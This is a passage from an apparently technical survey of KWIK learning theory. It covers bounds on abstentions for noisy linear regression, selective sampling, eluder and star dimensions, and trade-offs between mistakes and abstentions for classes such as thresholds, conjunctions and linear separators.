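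The trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries, starts at n and stays positive. Each abstention lowers it by at least α₀²/2, so the learner abstains at most 2n/α₀² times. Since α₀ is of order ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound is of order n/ε⁴, which is smaller than Strehl and Littman's by a factor of about n². The algorithm also needs only about n² operations per step, because it updates Q directly and doesn't have to store past inputs.

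The counting is sound, but the proof of accuracy doesn't fit the KWIK protocol. It treats the error on x as a weighted sum of past noise and applies Azuma's inequality, which requires each noise term to be unpredictable when its weight is set. But an adaptive adversary chooses x, which determines the weights, after the noise has affected the labels. The proof also adds up failure probabilities assuming that Q shrinks even on steps where the learner answers, which would require a label on every step. A refined version of the report by Walsh and colleagues, also from 2009, claims an improvement only in computing time and storage.

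Walsh and colleagues used regression to estimate the probabilities of outcomes that a learner can't always count separately. For example, an action might leave a robot holding object X with one probability and object Y with another. If the robot already holds both, the two outcomes look the same, so the learner can't tell which count to increase. It observes only whether an event occurred whose probability is the sum of the two probabilities. But it can treat the outcomes as the input [1, 1] and record a label of 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Noisy linear regression then recovers the separate probabilities, provided that the learner also sees situations in which the outcomes look different.

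### When the inputs are fixed in advance

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009), in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, reached a bound of order n/ε² on the number of abstentions against an oblivious adversary. In their setting, each label is +1 or −1 with average θ·x, and the learner decides at each step whether to request it. A request corresponds to an abstention because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's estimate of θ·x is within ε of the truth on every step without a request.

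Their algorithm measures uncertainty by r = xᵀA⁻¹x, where A is the identity matrix plus XᵀX plus xxᵀ, the contribution of the current input. After N labels in the same direction as x, r is about 1/N. The algorithm requests a label when its margin for noise and regularization exceeds ε, which can happen only if r is at least about ε² divided by a logarithmic factor. Over N requests, however, the values of r can add up to at most n ln(1 + N/n). Dividing this limit by the smallest possible r gives the bound on requests:

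N = O((n/ε²) · ln(T/δ) · ln(ln(T/δ)/ε))

T is the number of steps in the run. It appears because the algorithm divides δ among the steps, allowing δ/(t(t + 1)) for step t. Each step may bring a new input, which combines the past noise in a new way, so each step carries its own risk of error. As t grows, the permitted risk shrinks and the algorithm needs more data, so it must occasionally abstain again even on an input that keeps recurring.

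The factor (n/ε²) ln(T/δ) grows slowly with the number of steps T. With n = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 9,900 after a thousand steps, 16,800 after a million and 23,700 after a billion. For any realistic run it stays far below n³/ε⁴, which is 10 million at these values, and a supervisor who knows the length of the run can plan for the queries. But the number eventually exceeds any limit set in advance, so the algorithm has sublinear queries and no KWIK bound. Balsubramani lists the two results as n³/ε⁴ and n/ε² in a notation that leaves out logarithms, which hides this difference.

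Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also showed that order n/ε² labels are necessary for arbitrarily small ε and high confidence. It wouldn't work for the learner to request them all at the start, because the adversary could present uninformative inputs during that period.

They tested the algorithm on 10,000 random points on a circle, with two weights and δ = 0.1. The number of requests grew in proportion to 1/ε², which matches the theory. The largest error always stayed below ε, usually by a wide margin, and hardly changed with ε. They called the algorithm "dramatically underconfident". For their remaining tests they set ε to 1 and removed the step number from the rule. This stops the requests from growing with T, but the proof doesn't cover the modified rule.

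### What an adaptive adversary adds

An adaptive adversary can choose inputs that amplify the learner's errors. Suppose a learner has estimated 100 weights, each with an independent error of typically 0.01, and every entry of an input of length 1 is +0.1 or −0.1. If the adversary fixes the signs in advance, the errors partly cancel, and the prediction is typically off by 0.01. An adversary that has seen the labels and knows the true weights can choose signs that match the errors, so they all add up and the prediction is off by about 0.08. In n dimensions, this increases the error by a factor of order √n, and offsetting the increase with more data takes about n times as many labels.

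Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2010), in *Robust Selective Sampling from Single and Multiple Teachers*, proved a bound against adaptive adversaries with this extra factor of n. Their learner requests at most order (n²/ε²) ln²(T/δ) labels, plus one for each input where θ·x is within ε of zero. It makes these additional requests because it only has to predict the sign of θ·x, and asks whenever the sign is in doubt. An adversary can present such inputs forever, so this isn't a KWIK bound either.

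Their analysis nevertheless leads to a finite bound on abstentions for a learner that must estimate θ·x itself. They bound the squared error on x by a product of two factors. The first depends on x and the stored inputs and is essentially r. The second depends only on the labels seen so far, so a bound on it holds for every x the adversary might choose. Since the estimate changes only when a label arrives, the learner can divide δ among the labels instead of the steps, which replaces ln(T/δ) with a logarithm of the number of labels. If the learner abstains whenever the bound on its error exceeds ε, the limit on the sum of r gives order n²/ε² abstentions, up to logarithms of n, 1/ε and 1/δ, regardless of the length of the run.

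| Result for linear functions | Adversary | Order, without constants and minor logarithms | n = 10, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | Adaptive | n | 10 |
| Strehl and Littman | Adaptive | n³/ε⁴ | 10,000,000 |
| Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Oblivious | (n/ε²) ln(T/δ) | 1,000 × ln(T/δ) |
| Argument of Dekel and colleagues, with δ divided among labels | Adaptive | n²/ε² | 10,000 |
| Lower bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues | Oblivious | n/ε² | 1,000 |

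Ignoring logarithmic factors, the upper bound against an adaptive adversary is therefore n times the lower bound.

### Kernels

A kernel method replaces the input with a longer, often infinite, list of features and learns a function that is linear in those features. Some kernels can approximate any continuous function this way. The number of weights n is then useless as a measure of difficulty. *Better Algorithms for Selective Sampling* (Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi, 2011) instead uses ln|A|, the logarithm of the determinant of A, which measures how many directions the stored inputs actually occupy. It also drops the assumption that the learner knows the length of the true weight vector, but its bounds then have extra terms.

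The adaptive argument then limits the number of labels N to order (ln|A|)²/ε², up to further logarithmic factors. This gives a finite bound only if (ln|A|)² grows sufficiently more slowly than N. Whether it does depends on the kernel and the range of inputs. In experiments with Gaussian kernels, which treat nearby inputs as similar, Orabona and Cesa-Bianchi found that (ln|A|)² grew faster than linearly and that their version of Dekel and colleagues' algorithm performed badly.

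Some kernels have no finite bound on abstentions. If infinitely many inputs have mutually perpendicular feature vectors of length 1, an adversary can present them one at a time and label each 0. Even if the weight vector has length at most 1, these labels don't rule out a value of 1 on the next input, so the learner has to abstain every time.

### Functions with a curved output

Generalized linear functions pass the weighted sum through a fixed curve. In logistic regression, an S-shaped curve turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers analyze such classes with the eluder dimension, which extends linear independence to other functions. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some pair of functions in the class nearly agrees on all the earlier inputs but differs by more than ε on that one. For linear functions it is of order n, up to a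 logarithmic factor.

With exact labels, the eluder dimension directly bounds the number of abstentions, since a learner needs to abstain only when two functions that fit the data differ by more than ε. With noise, the learner keeps every function that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one, and abstains when their predictions differ too much. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the eluder dimension to bound how often that happens. For linear functions, this method again gives a bound of order n²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

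Few classes have a small eluder dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (2021) lists the established cases: functions on finitely many inputs, linear functions with bounded weights, and generalized linear functions whose link function has a slope bounded away from zero. Quadratic functions also qualify because they are linear in the products of pairs of coordinates. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) bounds their eluder dimension by order p² for p coordinates, up to logarithmic factors.

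The condition on the slope matters because different weights can give nearly the same output where the curve is flat. The bound for generalized linear functions in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* therefore depends on the ratio of the steepest slope to the flattest. For the logistic curve between −5 and 5, this ratio is about 38, and it grows exponentially as the range widens. A ReLU neuron, a basic unit of neural networks, outputs 0 whenever its weighted sum is negative, so its slope there is zero. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, even a single ReLU neuron has an exponentially large eluder dimension.

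*Eluder dimension* (2026) proves a lower bound for generalized linear functions by constructing a sequence of inputs on which the true weighted sum is always −S/2, where S is the maximum length of a weight vector in the class. For each input, one alternative weight vector gives a sum of 0, and the other alternatives give sums close to −S/2. On a logistic curve with S = 10, the true probability is about 0.7% on every input, while an alternative predicts 50% on one input and almost the true probability on the rest. The learner therefore has to test the alternatives almost one at a time, because each label gives information about little more than one of them.

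## Singletons, thresholds and conjunctions, which force too many abstentions

Like the weights behind a logistic curve, some very simple yes/no rules force a KWIK learner to abstain too often, even when labels are exact. It may have to abstain a million times to learn a rule that a learner allowed to guess can learn with a few mistakes.

### Three simple classes

A singleton rule outputs "yes" for exactly one input. Sayedi and colleagues use this class to show how demanding the KWIK framework is. Suppose a safe opens with a single code of n bits, and the learner must predict whether a given code will open it. A learner that may guess can answer "no" until the right code comes up. It then knows the rule, so its mistake bound is 1. A KWIK learner can't answer "no" to an untried code, because that code might be the right one. If the adversary saves the right code for last, the learner abstains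 on all the others, a total of 2ⁿ − 1 abstentions, or 1,048,575 for n = 20.

Allowing the learner to fail with probability δ barely reduces its abstentions. Any untried code could be the right one, so the learner can answer "no" to it with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, it still abstains on about 95% of the codes.

If the codes can have any length, there are infinitely many of them, and the adversary never has to reveal the right one. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016) prove in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* that no finite number of abstentions is then enough for a learner that must never be wrong, even though the mistake bound is still 1.

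Thresholds on a finite line behave similarly. If 2ⁿ − 1 points separate 2ⁿ possible cut-offs, a guessing learner that follows the majority of the remaining cut-offs makes at most n mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Against a KWIK learner, the adversary starts at the right-hand end and moves left one point at a time, labeling every point "no". Each label eliminates only one cut-off, so the learner abstains 2ⁿ − 1 times. With 1,023 points, the KWIK learner abstains 1,023 times, while the guessing learner makes at most ten mistakes. A learner that could choose its own inputs would also need only ten labels, using binary search, but a KWIK learner has to take the inputs it gets.

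A conjunction outputs "yes" only if every condition in a certain set holds. Suppose an office approves an application if it includes every required document. There are n possible documents, and any subset of them might be required. A guessing learner starts with all n on its list of required documents and rejects any application that lacks one on the list. It never wrongly approves an application, because the list always includes every document that is required. When it wrongly rejects one, the missing documents can't be required, so it crosses them off. Each mistake removes at least one document from the list, so the learner makes at most n mistakes.

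A KWIK learner learns little from a rejection, which shows only that at least one of the missing documents is required. Suppose all n documents are required, and the adversary sends applications in order of how many documents they contain, starting with none. As far as the learner can tell, each new application might contain exactly the required documents, because every earlier application lacked at least one of the documents in it. The learner must therefore abstain on every incomplete application, 2ⁿ − 1 times in all.

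Conjunctions often allow negative conditions too, such as the absence of a document. The guessing learner then starts with all 2n conditions on its list. Its first mistake removes n of them and each later mistake removes at least one, so it makes at most n + 1 mistakes. Li and colleagues compared this bound with an exponential lower bound on abstentions, but their 2008 and 2011 papers give different exponents. A direct count gives exactly 2ⁿ abstentions, the number of possible inputs. Suppose the target fixes every attribute but one, so that it is true for exactly two inputs.

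1. The adversary first presents the 2ⁿ − 2 inputs with the label "no". The learner abstains on each, because some conjunction answers "yes" to that input alone.
2. It then presents one of the two "yes" inputs. The learner abstains, because the other might be the only one.
3. It presents the last input. The learner abstains again, because the rule might fix the remaining attribute as well.

No KWIK learner can do better than memorization on this class. The same argument, with the two labels exchanged, covers disjunctions, which output "yes" if at least one condition holds.

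### Betting on the uninformative label

In 2011, Li and colleagues explained the gap between the two models with a two-player game tree. Each node is a set of hypotheses still possible. The adversary picks an input on which those hypotheses disagree, and each of the two labels leads to a smaller set.

In the mistake-bound game, the adversary scores a point only when the learner guesses wrong, so the learner can guess the label that would give it less information. For the safe, that label is "no". If the guess is right, the adversary scores nothing, and if it is wrong, the learner has found the code. A KWIK learner can't guess, so it abstains when it doesn't know the label. The adversary then scores a point whichever label is correct, and it can choose the label that allows more abstentions later.

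Zhang and Chaudhuri give recursive formulas for both games. Let V be a finite set of remaining hypotheses, and let V(x, y) be those that give label y to input x. The best mistake bound M and the best KWIK bound K are

M(V) = 1 + maxₓ min_y M(V(x, y))

K(V) = 1 + maxₓ max_y K(V(x, y))

where x ranges over the inputs on which V disagrees. Both are zero when V contains one hypothesis. The formulas differ only in "min" and "max". With m singletons left, "yes" leaves one hypothesis and "no" leaves m − 1. The minimum gives M = 1, and the maximum gives K = m − 1. With eight possible cut-offs, the adversary does best in the mistake-bound game by splitting them evenly, into four, two and one, for three mistakes. In the KWIK game it does best by removing one at a time, for seven abstentions.

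### When |H| − 1 abstentions are necessary

Enumeration guarantees at most |H| − 1 abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues show that an adversary can force that many if every set of two or more hypotheses from H has an input on which one hypothesis gives one label and all the others give the opposite label. The adversary presents that input and announces the majority's label, which eliminates only one hypothesis. It then repeats this with the remaining hypotheses.

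The condition is also necessary. If an adversary can force |H| − 1 abstentions, each label must eliminate exactly one hypothesis. In any smaller subset of H, the first hypothesis eliminated is therefore singled out by the input whose label eliminated it.

Singletons meet the condition because each gives "yes" to an input that no other singleton does. Among thresholds, only the rightmost remaining cut-off gives "yes" to the point just before it. Among conjunctions without negation, only a remaining rule with the fewest conditions gives "yes" to the input that satisfies exactly those conditions. The bar with four patrons fails the condition because the first abstention eliminates at least three pairs.

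Parities are at the other extreme. A parity rule selects some of the input's bits and answers "yes" if an odd number of them are 1. As with linear functions, the labels of two inputs determine the label of another, the input whose bits are 1 exactly where those two differ. Any input whose label the learner can't yet derive splits the remaining rules in half, so with d bits the learner abstains at most d times. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with Policy Space Generalization* (2020) shows that an adversary can force a guessing learner to make d mistakes, so guessing does no better in the worst case.

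| Class | Hypotheses | Best mistake bound | Best KWIK bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singletons, 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,575 |
| Thresholds, 2²⁰ cut-offs | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Conjunctions without negation, 20 conditions | 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,575 |
| Parities, 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 |

All four classes have the same number of hypotheses, so the size of a class can't determine its KWIK bound.

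### The number that determines the KWIK bound

Li and colleagues left open which number determines the best possible KWIK bound. For exact yes/no labels and a learner that must never be wrong, the answer follows from the enumeration algorithm. Let K be the length of the longest input sequence x₁, …, x_m such that, for some target h* in H and every i, some hypothesis in H agrees with h* on x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ but disagrees with it on xᵢ. Then K is the best possible KWIK bound.

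- **No learner can guarantee fewer than K abstentions.** The adversary presents the longest sequence. At each step, h* and some other hypothesis both fit everything the learner has seen but give different labels, so it has to abstain.
- **Enumeration never needs more than K.** Whenever it abstains, some hypothesis fits all earlier labels and differs from h* on the current input. The inputs on which enumeration abstains therefore form a sequence of the required kind.

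If such sequences can be arbitrarily long, no finite KWIK bound exists. For finite classes, Zhang and Chaudhuri's second formula also equals K, because taking the maximum at every node finds the longest path in the tree.

### How K relates to the eluder dimension and the star number

K is one version of the eluder dimension, which *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced to study programs that choose actions and learn from the rewards.

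Their original definition differs from K in two ways. It applies to real-valued functions and counts two functions as agreeing on the past if their squared differences on all earlier inputs add up to at most ε². This makes no difference for labels of 0 and 1 when ε is below 1, since a single disagreement already adds 1 to the sum. The definition also allows a new pair of functions at every step, whereas K requires every pair to include the same target.

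That freedom can make the original dimension larger than the KWIK bound, as it does for the following class of six hypotheses on five inputs.

| Hypothesis | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the order a, b, c, d, e, every input separates some pair of hypotheses that agrees on all earlier inputs, so the original dimension is 5. But the pairs for b and c come from hypotheses 1 to 3, and those for d and e come from hypotheses 4 to 6. If the target is one of hypotheses 4 to 6, b and c can force abstentions only if they come before a. The labels of b and c then eliminate hypotheses 1 to 3, and a no longer causes any disagreement. The same argument applies to d and e if the target is one of hypotheses 1 to 3, so the KWIK bound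 is 4.

Later work often fixes the target. *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension* (Hanneke, 2024) uses this version for discrete labels, where it is exactly K.

The star number has the stricter requirement that each alternative hypothesis disagree with the target on its own input and agree with it on all the others in the sequence, including the later ones. The adversary can then force an abstention on every input, whatever order they come in. Singletons have a star number of 2ⁿ − 1, equal to their KWIK bound. Thresholds have a star number of only 2, because moving the cut-off past several points changes all their labels. For conjunctions without negation over 20 possible conditions, the adversary can force at least 184,756 abstentions in any order, one for each input that satisfies exactly ten conditions.

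The star number and the VC dimension together determine how many labels an active learner needs when it sees random unlabeled inputs and chooses which labels to request. The star number is never larger than the eluder dimension, and for thresholds it is far smaller. A class that needs few labels in active learning may therefore still force a great many abstentions when an adversary controls the order of the inputs.

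Singletons and thresholds are the two basic sources of long sequences. In a sequence of the kind that defines K, each alternative first differs from the target on its own input. On each later input, it may agree with the target or differ again. If a group of alternatives always agrees with the target on later inputs, it behaves like singletons, and if it always differs, it behaves like thresholds. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* proves that every long sequence includes one of these patterns, using an argument from Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that any sufficiently large structure must contain. If the KWIK bound is 4¹⁰, or about a million, one pattern must have length at least 10. Much longer patterns aren't guaranteed, since for some classes both patterns' lengths are only logarithmic in the eluder dimension.

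### Infinite classes

For yes/no labels, Hanneke proves that the eluder dimension is between log₂|H| and |H| − 1 for a finite class H, and infinite for every infinite class. The lower bound holds because, as long as more than one hypothesis remains, the adversary can find an input on which they disagree and announce the label that more of them give. At least half of the hypotheses survive each time, so the adversary can force at least log₂|H| abstentions. If infinitely many hypotheses remain, at least one of the two labels leaves infinitely many, so the adversary can choose that label and continue indefinitely.

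With exact yes/no labels, therefore, a class has a finite KWIK bound if and only if the class is finite. This is much more restrictive than the mistake-bound model, in which a learner makes at most one mistake on an infinite class of singletons. Hanneke also proves that no infinite class with yes/no labels has both a finite Littlestone dimension and a finite star number. Every infinite class is thus hard for a guessing learner, for a KWIK learner in any order of inputs, or for both.

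This result does not apply to linear functions because their labels can take infinitely many values, so one label can eliminate all but a tiny part of the class. Hanneke's simplest example is the infinite class of constant functions whose value may be any natural number, where a single label identifies the function.

A linear classifier outputs only the sign of a weighted sum plus a constant, and losing the exact value removes the finite bound on abstentions. In the plane, the classifier's boundary is a straight line. However many points are placed on a circle, for each of them some line separates it from the rest, so the adversary can use the points as singletons. Three exact values of the sum are enough to learn the function in the plane, but no finite number of signs is enough to learn the classifier.

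### Real-valued outputs and noise

When outputs are numbers and labels are exact, the eluder dimension at scale ε is still an upper bound on the number of abstentions, but it may be too high. For linear functions with n weights, n abstentions are enough, but the dimension is of order n·ln(R/ε), where R is the greatest length of the weight vector. The logarithmic factor appears because the dimension leaves out small differences on past inputs that exact labels would reveal.

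An infinite class of real-valued functions can still have a finite bound on abstentions. One example is the class of functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. When a new input is at most ε from an earlier one, the learner can predict the earlier input's label, so it abstains only on inputs more than ε apart. With ε = 0.1, there can be at most ten such inputs.

The relevant measure of size is the covering number, the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within a given margin on all inputs at once. Hanneke proves that, for functions with values between 0 and 1, the eluder dimension at scale ε is infinite if the covering number at margin ε is infinite, and finite if the covering number at a margin below ε/2 is finite. Many common classes of functions have infinite covering numbers.

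Finite covering numbers also suffice for a KWIK bound with noisy labels. Suppose every function in the class is within ε/4 of one of N functions. The learner can treat these N functions as forecasters, at least one of which is always accurate to within ε/4, and apply the noisy union rule. It then abstains at most O((N/ε²) ln(N/δ)) times.

For yes/no observations whose probabilities stay between 1/4 and 3/4, finite covering numbers are necessary too. If the covering number is infinite at some margin, Hanneke's result gives arbitrarily long input sequences for a fixed target. At each step, some alternative clearly differs from the target on the new input, but its total squared difference on all earlier inputs is small. The learner can't reliably detect such a small difference from noisy labels, so for small enough ε and δ it must abstain at every step with at least some fixed probability.

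This determines which of these classes have finite bounds at every accuracy, but not the size of those bounds. The covering number of the linear functions grows exponentially with n, while the direct analysis of noisy linear regression gives order n²/ε² abstentions.

All these bounds require the target to be in the class. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that they can fail when the labels may differ from the target on even one input. If H contains a single hypothesis and the labels always follow it, the learner never needs to abstain. But if the labels may differ from that hypothesis at one unknown point of an infinite domain, every new input might be the exception, and no finite number of abstentions is enough to avoid all mistakes. A learner that may make one mistake doesn't need to abstain.

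## Allowing a few mistakes to save many abstentions

A KWIK learner that must recognize the one code that opens a safe may abstain a million times, while a learner allowed one mistake never has to abstain. Sayedi and colleagues studied learners that may make at most k mistakes in the whole run and try to abstain as rarely as possible. Labels are exact, the target is in the class, and the learner sees the correct label after every round. When k = 0, this is KWIK learning of yes/no rules. When k is at least log₂|H|, the learner never has to abstain because it can follow the majority of the version space every time.

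For budgets in between, their algorithm checks how evenly the version space splits on each input. If the minority has more than s hypotheses, the learner abstains. Otherwise it gives the majority's answer.

Suppose the learner is allowed one mistake and s = √|H|. When it abstains, more than √|H| hypotheses predict each label, so either label eliminates more than √|H| of them. This can happen fewer than √|H| times. When the learner answers and is wrong, only the minority survives, which is at most √|H| hypotheses. The learner can't make another mistake, so it switches to enumeration and abstains at most √|H| − 1 more times. In total, it abstains fewer than 2√|H| times.

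The proof for larger budgets repeats this step. The threshold starts at s = |H|^(k/(k+1)). Before the first mistake, each abstention removes more than s hypotheses, so there are at most |H|/s = |H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. The first mistake leaves at most s hypotheses and a budget of k − 1. The learner then sets a new threshold for the smaller problem and starts again. If the bound already holds for k − 1 mistakes, the rest of the run takes at most k·s^(1/k) = k|H|^(1/(k+1)) abstentions. Adding the two parts gives the bound for k mistakes:

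(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1))

For a million hypotheses, enumeration may need 999,999 abstentions. Permitting one mistake reduces the bound to 2,000, two reduce it to 300, and five to 60. With 19 permitted mistakes, a learner using the majority rule never has to abstain. Sayedi and colleagues add that a learner permitted one mistake can lower its bound to about √(2|H|), or 1,414 here, by adjusting the threshold as the version space shrinks.

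### The egg-dropping puzzle

The sharper count comes from a well-known puzzle. *The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) analyzes it for a building with 36 floors and two identical eggs. An egg breaks if it falls from above a certain unknown floor and otherwise survives undamaged. The task is to find that floor with as few drops as possible in the worst case. With one egg, the only safe method is to start at the first floor and go up one floor at a time. With two eggs, eight drops are enough. The first egg falls from floors 8, 15, 21, 26, 30, 33, 35 and 36 until it breaks. The second egg then tests the floors in the last gap from the bottom up. The gaps shrink by one because every drop of the first egg leaves one fewer drop for the second.

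The highest safe floor can be anything from 0 to 36, so there are 37 possible answers. A learner with 37 hypotheses and one permitted mistake can use the same numbers. It starts with a threshold of eight and predicts the majority's label if the minority has at most that many hypotheses. If the prediction is wrong, at most eight hypotheses remain, and enumeration needs at most seven abstentions, so mistakes and abstentions total at most eight. If the minority is larger than eight, the learner abstains, which leaves at most 28 hypotheses, and lowers its threshold to seven. It lowers the threshold by one again after each further abstention.

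A mistake is like a broken egg in the egg-dropping puzzle, since it uses up one of a limited number but leaves few possibilities. An abstention is like a drop that doesn't break the egg. The puzzle needs k + 1 eggs to match k mistakes because you have to test the last egg one floor at a time, like a learner that has no mistakes left.

Boardman proves that n drops with k eggs can cover C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k) floors, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. In 2015, Balsubramani suggested that results on the puzzle could tighten the bound for learners. Zhang and Chaudhuri proved such a bound the next year by a more general method. For any finite class, a learner can keep its mistakes and abstentions together to at most the largest t for which

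1 + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|

They also proved that an adversary can force this many abstentions on the class of thresholds, so no upper bound that depends only on k and |H| can be lower.

| Mistakes allowed | Simple bound on abstentions, a million hypotheses | Mistakes plus abstentions, a million thresholds, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 |
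| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |
| 19 | 0, by following the majority | 19 |

### Disjunctions and linear separators

The general algorithm has to count the hypotheses on each side, which is impractical when there are exponentially many. Sayedi and colleagues therefore give faster algorithms for two classes.

One is the class of monotone disjunctions, which have no negated conditions. Suppose a patient is allergic to some of n ingredients, and a meal causes a reaction if it contains at least one of them. A KWIK learner may have to abstain 2ⁿ − 1 times to learn this rule. The faster algorithm sorts the ingredients into harmful, harmless and undecided. All start as undecided.

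1. If the meal contains a harmful ingredient, the learner predicts a reaction.
2. If all the ingredients are harmless, it predicts no reaction.
3. If one ingredient is undecided and the rest are harmless, it abstains. The label shows whether that ingredient is harmful.
4. If two or more are undecided and none is harmful, it predicts a reaction. If this is wrong, all the ingredients in the meal are harmless.

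Each abstention settles one ingredient, and each mistake settles at least two. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore abstains at most n − 2M times, and M is at most n/2. With 20 ingredients, depending on the sequence of meals, it might make ten mistakes and never abstain, make five and abstain ten times, or make none and abstain 20 times. A learner that always guesses may make 20 mistakes. Since mistakes and abstentions together never exceed n, the new learner does better in the worst case whenever an abstention is less harmful than a mistake.

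A refinement reduces the maximum number of mistakes to n/3. The learner now also abstains when a meal contains two undecided ingredients. If the patient reacts, the learner records that at least one of the pair is harmful, and it can predict a reaction to any later meal that contains both. The number of abstentions rises to at most 3n/2 − 3M. With 20 ingredients, the learner makes at most six mistakes and abstains at most 30 times.

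*Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) goes further, giving an algorithm that makes at most εn mistakes for any fixed fraction ε, while its abstentions grow only in proportion to n. The constant of proportionality grows doubly exponentially in 1/ε, so the result is mainly about how the numbers scale. A second algorithm reduces the mistakes to order n·log log n/log n, with order n²·log log n abstentions and a computing time of about n³ per answer.

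They also proved that this is close to the limit. If the number of mistakes grows more slowly than n/log n, the number of abstentions must grow faster than any polynomial in n. With 1,000 ingredients there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses, and the general bound is about 97,000 abstentions if the learner is allowed 100 mistakes. If it is allowed only ten, the bound exceeds 10²⁸.

The other class is linear separators, or linear classifiers. Like thresholds on a continuous range, they have infinite Littlestone dimension, so without further assumptions no fixed budget of mistakes gives a finite bound on abstentions. Sayedi and colleagues assume that all inputs have length 1 and that there is a margin γ, meaning that some weight vector of length 1 gives every input a weighted sum at least γ away from zero.

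For an infinite class, the version space is measured by its volume instead of by counting hypotheses. Here the version space is the set of all weight vectors in a box that fit the labels so far. Vectors close enough to the true one also classify every input correctly, so the volume never falls below a certain minimum. In d dimensions, the ratio of the initial volume to this minimum is R = (1 + √d/γ)^d, which replaces |H|.

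If the smaller part holds at most 1/C of the volume, where C = R^(1/k), the learner gives the answer that the larger part supports. Each mistake then divides the volume by at least C, so the learner makes at most k mistakes. If the smaller part holds more than 1/C of the volume, the learner abstains, and the label removes more than 1/C of the volume, which limits the abstentions to C ln R. Computing the volumes exactly would take too long in high dimensions, so the algorithm estimates them by drawing random vectors from the version space. Sampling raises the bound by a constant factor and adds a small probability of failure.

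With exact volumes, two dimensions and a margin of 0.1, the bound is 1,246 abstentions for one permitted mistake, 82 for two and 16 for five. In ten dimensions with the same margin, the bound is over a billion for two permitted mistakes and about 1,100 for ten. Balsubramani points out that the number of permitted mistakes has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions to keep the abstentions manageable.

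### The exact trade-off for any class

The bounds in |H| describe the worst class of a given size, and many classes are easier. Zhang and Chaudhuri's extended Littlestone dimension gives the exact trade-off between mistakes and abstentions for each class. It uses a version of Littlestone's tree in which each node has three edges. Two solid edges, one for each label, represent mistakes. The third edge is dashed, represents an abstention, and leads to the same child as one of the solid edges.

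At each node, the adversary presents an input. If the learner answers, the adversary declares the answer wrong and follows the solid edge for the other label. If the learner abstains, the adversary announces the label on the dashed edge and follows that edge. The learner therefore either makes a mistake or abstains at every node. The extended Littlestone dimension for a budget of k mistakes is the largest m such that, in some tree, every path with at most k solid edges has length at least m.

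An adversary with such a tree can force a total of m mistakes and abstentions on any deterministic learner that stays within the budget, because that learner's path has at most k solid edges. The optimal learner never exceeds this total. For each disputed input, it chooses the reply that minimizes this dimension for the hypotheses and budget that would remain, assuming the least favorable label. Each mistake or abstention then lowers the dimension by at least one.

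For a finite set V with at least two hypotheses and a budget of at least one, the dimension E follows from the recursion

E(V, k) = 1 + maxₓ max_y min(E(V(x, y), k), E(V(x, ȳ), k − 1))

where ȳ is the label opposite to y, and x ranges over the inputs on which V disagrees. The adversary chooses the input x and the label y that it will announce after an abstention. The learner then takes the better of two options: it can abstain and keep its budget, or answer y, be wrong and continue with the hypotheses that predict ȳ. With no budget, only the first option exists, and the formula becomes the one for the KWIK bound. When k equals the Littlestone dimension, E equals it too.

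For thresholds with eight possible cut-offs, a KWIK learner may need to abstain seven times. If it is allowed one mistake, it needs at most three abstentions and mistakes combined. When the minority has at most three hypotheses, the learner follows the majority, and a mistake leaves at most three hypotheses and so at most two more abstentions. When the split is four to four, it abstains, which leaves four hypotheses. It can then follow the majority, since a mistake leaves at most two hypotheses and so at most one more abstention.

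For some infinite classes, allowing one more mistake reduces the number of abstentions needed from unbounded to zero. One such class contains the rules that answer "yes" on at most five unknown inputs from an infinite set. A learner allowed five mistakes can answer "no" to every new input and never abstain, but Zhang and Chaudhuri show that no finite number of abstentions is enough if it is allowed four or fewer.

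A learner can also hedge by naming several labels instead of abstaining. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies hypotheses that allow more than one label for an input. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis rules out. Depending on the hypothesis class, the best mistake bound over N rounds is constant, of order √N, or of order N, up to logarithmic factors.

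### Targets that differ from the class on a few inputs

Zhang and Chaudhuri's result for a single exception extends to several exceptions. If the target may differ from some hypothesis on up to l unknown inputs, a learner for certain classes must be allowed at least l mistakes, because the adversary can make each of the learner's first l answers on new inputs wrong. If the learner randomizes its replies, the same result holds for the expected numbers of mistakes and abstentions.

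If the class is finite and k is at least l, mistakes and abstentions together number at most

e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l))

where e ≈ 2.718. In effect, the first l mistakes pay for the exceptions, and only the rest reduce the number of abstentions. With a million hypotheses and three exceptions, the bound is about 10.9 million for a budget of three, 1,631 for five and 245 for eight.

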